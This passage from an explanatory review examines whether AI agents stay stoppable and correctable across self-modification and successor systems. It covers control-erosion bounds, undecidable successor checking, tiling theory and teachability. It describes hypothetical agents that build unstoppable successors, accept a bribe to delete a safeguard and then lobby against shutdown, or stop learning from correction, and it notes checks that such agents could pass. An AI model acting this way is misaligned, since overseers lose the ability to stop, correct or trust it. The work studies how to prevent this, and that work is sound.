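Control can also erode without any single act that removes it. Nayebi represents this with a meter L that runs from 0, when people have full control, to 1, when they have none. Each action pushes the meter up by an amount the designers assign to it, plus some random noise. For an agent that starts at 0 and keeps to the conditions, the probability that L ever exceeds a level λ within T rounds is at most

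exp(−λ²/(2T))

This bound is very weak. For λ close to 1, it is about 0.61 for a single round and 0.99 for fifty. The second condition alone gives a much better bound. If the meter starts at 0.1, can't fall below 0 and on average never rises, then the probability that it is at 1 in any given round is at most 0.1, however many rounds have passed. But this too depends on the designers assigning the right amounts. The model also assumes that doing nothing never reduces control, so it can't represent an agent that lets the stop control's battery run out.

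Small risks also add up over generations. Suppose each new generation preserves the principal's stop option with probability 0.99, independently of the others, and that a lost option never returns. The option then survives n generations with probability 0.99^n, which is about 0.90 after ten generations and about 0.61 after fifty. To keep the risk of losing the option over fifty generations to 1%, each generation would have to preserve it with probability of about 0.9998.

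If losing control of a generation leaves the principal in the running example with only Go, its expected utility after fifty generations falls from 7.8 to about 5.5. The probability of losing control grows faster when an agent creates several successors at once. If every system builds two more, there are 126 descendants after six generations, and the probability that all of them can still be stopped is about 0.28.

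The chance that a shutdown option survives many generations of successor systems depends heavily on whether errors in different generations are independent. If every generation copies the same shutdown code, and there is a 1% chance that the code is flawed, the option survives fifty generations with probability 0.99. Copying can therefore be much safer than redesigning the code each time, although a flaw would affect every system at once. Errors could also compound, with each slightly less careful system building a successor that is less careful still.

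The other assumption is that nobody can undo the loss. If people could restore a lost stop option with probability one half in each generation, the option would be available about 98% of the time in the long run. A system that ignores orders may also resist repair, so it is much better to catch a faulty successor before it runs.

### Checking a successor before it runs

No general method can catch every faulty successor. Nayebi's Proposition 4 shows that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the definition. For any computer program, one can build an agent that simulates it, does something forbidden if the program halts, and otherwise does nothing. A perfect checker of agents could therefore determine whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

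Nayebi remarks that leaving out the condition on descendants quickly makes general oversight impossible. The proof never uses that condition, because it concerns arbitrary agents, but the condition matters in practice. If new agents inherit a known design, people can study that design once. Otherwise, they may have to examine whatever a successor has built, and no method works for all such systems. Engineers can still check many particular programs, especially ones written to be easy to check.

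A checker can also look only at a fixed number of steps. Nayebi argues that a computer can then check an agent in a reasonable time by running it repeatedly and estimating how often it violates the definition. In the proof, the agent passes if the estimate is below one quarter. An agent that builds an unstoppable successor in 1% of runs would almost always pass, even though a 1% rate per generation reduces the chance of keeping control to 0.61 over fifty generations. A successor could also behave well for longer than the check lasts.

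### Why an agent might keep or change its own design

An agent's own preferences could help prevent this loss of oversight if it had no wish to give up its safety properties. Researchers call the study of such properties *tiling* because the properties repeat from one version of an agent to the next, like tiles. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines one agent as *trusting* another if the first would not prefer to modify the second, given the chance. A set of properties tiles if an agent's earlier versions trust its later ones, at least with respect to changes that would violate those properties.

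In early work on tiling, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013) considered agents that act only on what they can prove. Suppose such an agent runs a plan only if it can prove the plan safe, and wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It can't foresee every plan the successor will consider, so it needs the general principle that any plan the successor proves safe is safe.

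Löb's theorem (1955), a result in mathematical logic, limits an agent's ability to prove that a successor's reasoning is sound. If a system of axioms can prove "if this system proves P, then P is true", it can already prove P. If a successor uses the same axioms, the agent can therefore confirm that the successor's proof of a plan's safety would be correct only if the agent could have proved the plan safe itself. If the axioms implied that everything provable from them is true, they would prove every statement, including false ones. The agent could trust a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor would have to build a still weaker one, so each generation could prove less than the last.

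Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Demski and colleagues build on this with results for agents that maximise expected utility in an unusual way. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Agreeing in advance to pay is worth $45 on average. An ordinary agent that sees heads will refuse, because paying can now only lose it money. Before the toss, it would therefore want to rewrite itself into an agent that pays.

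*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids this conflict by having the agent take the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance. One version chooses a complete policy, which specifies a response to every possible observation. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself, provided the world is *fair*, meaning that the agent's utility depends only on its outward behaviour. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it, so in a fair world the two are equally good. For example, a robot could pretend to solder its own circuits and then act as the altered robot would have.

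The proof is simple because the agent settles everything at the start, so no version of it has to trust another. Demski and colleagues want results for agents that can't predict what their successors will do, as would happen if the successors were more capable, so they also study an earlier version of the theory in which the agent chooses one response at a time.

That version can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice and forgets its first choice. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its other choice is red, it presses red, and it would gain by rewriting itself to press green both times. One theorem simply assumes such problems away. A more informative theorem shows that the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action under five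 assumptions:

1. Modifying a response has the same expected utility as knowing that the agent would have given the new response anyway.
2. Each self-modification changes the response to exactly one observation and can't force further self-modifications.
3. The agent's estimate of how well its best choice will turn out is at least as high as if it already knew which choice that was.
4. The agent is certain that choosing the best response to one observation by itself gives the same result as choosing it together with the response to another.
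5. The agent knows which rule it will use to decide, though not what it will choose.

Demski and colleagues compare the third assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They also say the result relies heavily on the agent's ability to reason about its own reasoning, and they present the proofs as sketches. For successor systems, the second assumption is the most restrictive, because building a new system usually changes many responses at once, and that system may build others.

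In Holtman's factory example, where the world is not fair, a creature called the Bribal Cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes the compensation that keeps it from lobbying. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and its successor then lobbies to delay the button press. The world is unfair because the reward depends on the agent's internal design, so pretending to accept wouldn't earn the cars.

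Adding a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the agent's goal raises the price to 5,006 cars. But the agent might then spend heavily to protect its goal from very unlikely events, such as meteorite strikes. Someone could also extort two cars from it with even a barely credible threat to change its goal.

Without a bribe, the agent in the factory is still willing to make changes that don't affect its behaviour. Before the press, it prefers petrol cars, which earn a reward of 2, to electric cars, which earn 1. It is indifferent to raising its reward for an electric car to 1.5, since it would still build petrol cars, but it refuses to raise the reward to 2. The tiling theorems allow the same indifference, because they show only that an agent never *strictly* prefers to modify itself. Indifference offers the principal little protection. For example, the agent with full compensation was equally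 willing to build an unstoppable line.

### An agent's trust and a principal's control

Tiling preserves whatever properties an agent has, including a goal that the principal would want to correct, so even a perfect tiling theorem wouldn't show that the principal keeps control. Suppose an agent whose only goal is to run the plan builds an exact copy of itself and gives the copy no stop control. The agent trusts the copy completely and has no reason to change it, but the principal has lost Redirect and Stop.

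The principal can also have control without the agent's trust. An agent might prefer a successor that doesn't obey the principal but still build one that does, perhaps because people have given it no choice. The principal then keeps all three options as long as the agent can't act on that preference.

Demski and colleagues suggest that tiling could bear on corrigibility if the AI system trusted the humans. A system that had no wish to alter or manipulate the people overseeing it would let them shut it down. A tiling theorem about a system's trust in its own later versions doesn't establish this attitude toward its principal. But if a system's design included both the attitude and a tendency to preserve the whole design, each successor would have a reason to pass both on.

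### Preserving the capacity to learn from correction

A successor may respond to Stop but no longer learn from its principal. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue that a self-modifying agent must preserve its *teachability*. They call an agent teachable if, after any series of permitted self-modifications, it can still take in new human information, such as corrections and changed goals, and use it in its decisions.

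An agent might lose the capacity to learn from human correction in three ways. It might simplify its internal concepts until it can no longer represent something like consent, so that it treats corrections about consent as noise. It might reduce the weight its learning rule gives to human feedback. Or it might change its procedure for approving edits so that it rejects any edit that would make it easier to teach. An agent could make each of these changes without hostility, simply to do better at its task.

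In the running example, if the agent can no longer learn from correction, the principal loses Redirect but keeps Stop. The principal's expected utility falls from 7.8 to 6, while every test of the stop control still succeeds. The loss can also be gradual. If each edit reduced the weight on human feedback by 5%, about 8% of the original weight would be left after fifty edits.

Wang and colleagues tested part of the idea on a small artificial classification task. They trained one learner up to a fixed limit and let another continue past it. The two reached almost the same accuracy, 91.7% and 91.5%. Both then received the same correction, which raised accuracy on new examples by 0.0050 ± 0.0039 for the first learner and 0.0044 ± 0.0033 for the second, so the ranges overlap almost completely. Neither learner could modify itself, and the second had only trained for longer. Wang and colleagues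 present the study as an illustration, and it gives little reason to think the effect is large or common.

One objection is that hard limits on what a system can do are safer than a capacity to learn. Wang and colleagues reply that such limits are necessary but control only present actions, while a self-modifying system can change the machinery that interprets them. This reply is convincing for rules inside the system, but less so for an external power switch, which works whether or not the system can learn.

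Another objection is that systems that keep receiving updates already remain correctable. Proponents of teachable systems reply that an update can run without changing anything important, for example if the system treats each correction as an isolated exception. A further objection is that staying teachable may reduce performance. Proponents accept this, but argue that high-stakes systems should give up a limited amount of performance to stay teachable.

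Wang and colleagues propose that a system should accept an edit to itself only if the edit at least maintains its performance and preserves its teachability. But an agent that could edit this rule could remove it. They therefore say that the rule must be enforced from outside, for instance by hardware or human approval, or must also apply to edits to itself. The principal therefore still needs a control that the agent can't disable.

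A teachable system may also accept corrections from an intruder, or from an agent that wants to turn it against its principal. And a principal that discovers a harmful plan while the system is carrying it out may need to stop it at once, before any teaching could take effect.

### Whether corrigibility should include successors

The condition on descendants makes corrigibility much harder to achieve, and some researchers would drop it from the definition. In *Simplifying Corrigibility*, Hudson (2024) reduces corrigibility to one property, which is that an agent doesn't resist shutdown or changes to its goals. Hudson regards only this property as *anti-natural*, meaning that a ranking of final outcomes can't straightforwardly capture it. Other safety properties can go into the agent's ordinary goal.

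Hudson agrees that creating an incorrigible successor would be disastrous, but so would steering an asteroid into the Earth or starting a nuclear war. All three are bad because they do irreversible damage. A goal that favoured low-impact, reversible outcomes would discourage all of them, so designers wouldn't need a special rule for successors. Such a goal would also favour building successors that people can switch off, because creating them is easier to reverse.

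Holtman's factory gives this view some support. The penalty that made the agent choose the stoppable line was part of its ordinary reward, separate from the compensation that stopped it from lobbying. But the engine line shows that the penalty's effect depends heavily on what it measures. Hudson admits that no method for low-impact behaviour is ready to use, and existing measures can miss this kind of harm. Relative reachability, for instance, doesn't penalise an agent for disabling its own stop control.

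Another commenter objected by asking how anyone could tell from the physical state of the universe in a hundred years whether a person had been manipulated in 2032. If a ranking of final outcomes can't reflect whether manipulation occurred, avoiding it seems to be anti-natural too. Hudson replied that the tools for this don't exist yet, and that low-impact behaviour would only have to prevent manipulation long enough to produce a fully aligned system.

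The same commenter doubted that the distinction matters, since developers can easily train an agent to care about history. For example, they can reward a robot for each backflip, even though its final position doesn't show how many it has done. Hudson answered that the robot needs to learn only some kinds of backflip, whereas a safe agent must avoid every kind of manipulation. This is a good reply about manipulation, but it also makes the problem of successors look harder, because a safe agent must also avoid every way of building a system that nobody can stop.

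Creating a successor may also have little immediate impact. A program on a rented server uses some electricity and changes almost nothing else at first, but its effects may come years later. To count them, the agent has to predict what the successor will do, including what it will build, which is hardest when the successor is more capable than the agent. If the agent can't predict this, it needs some assurance that the successor will also avoid irreversible harm and will build only systems that do the same. This is the self-referring condition again, applied to low impact instead of obedience.
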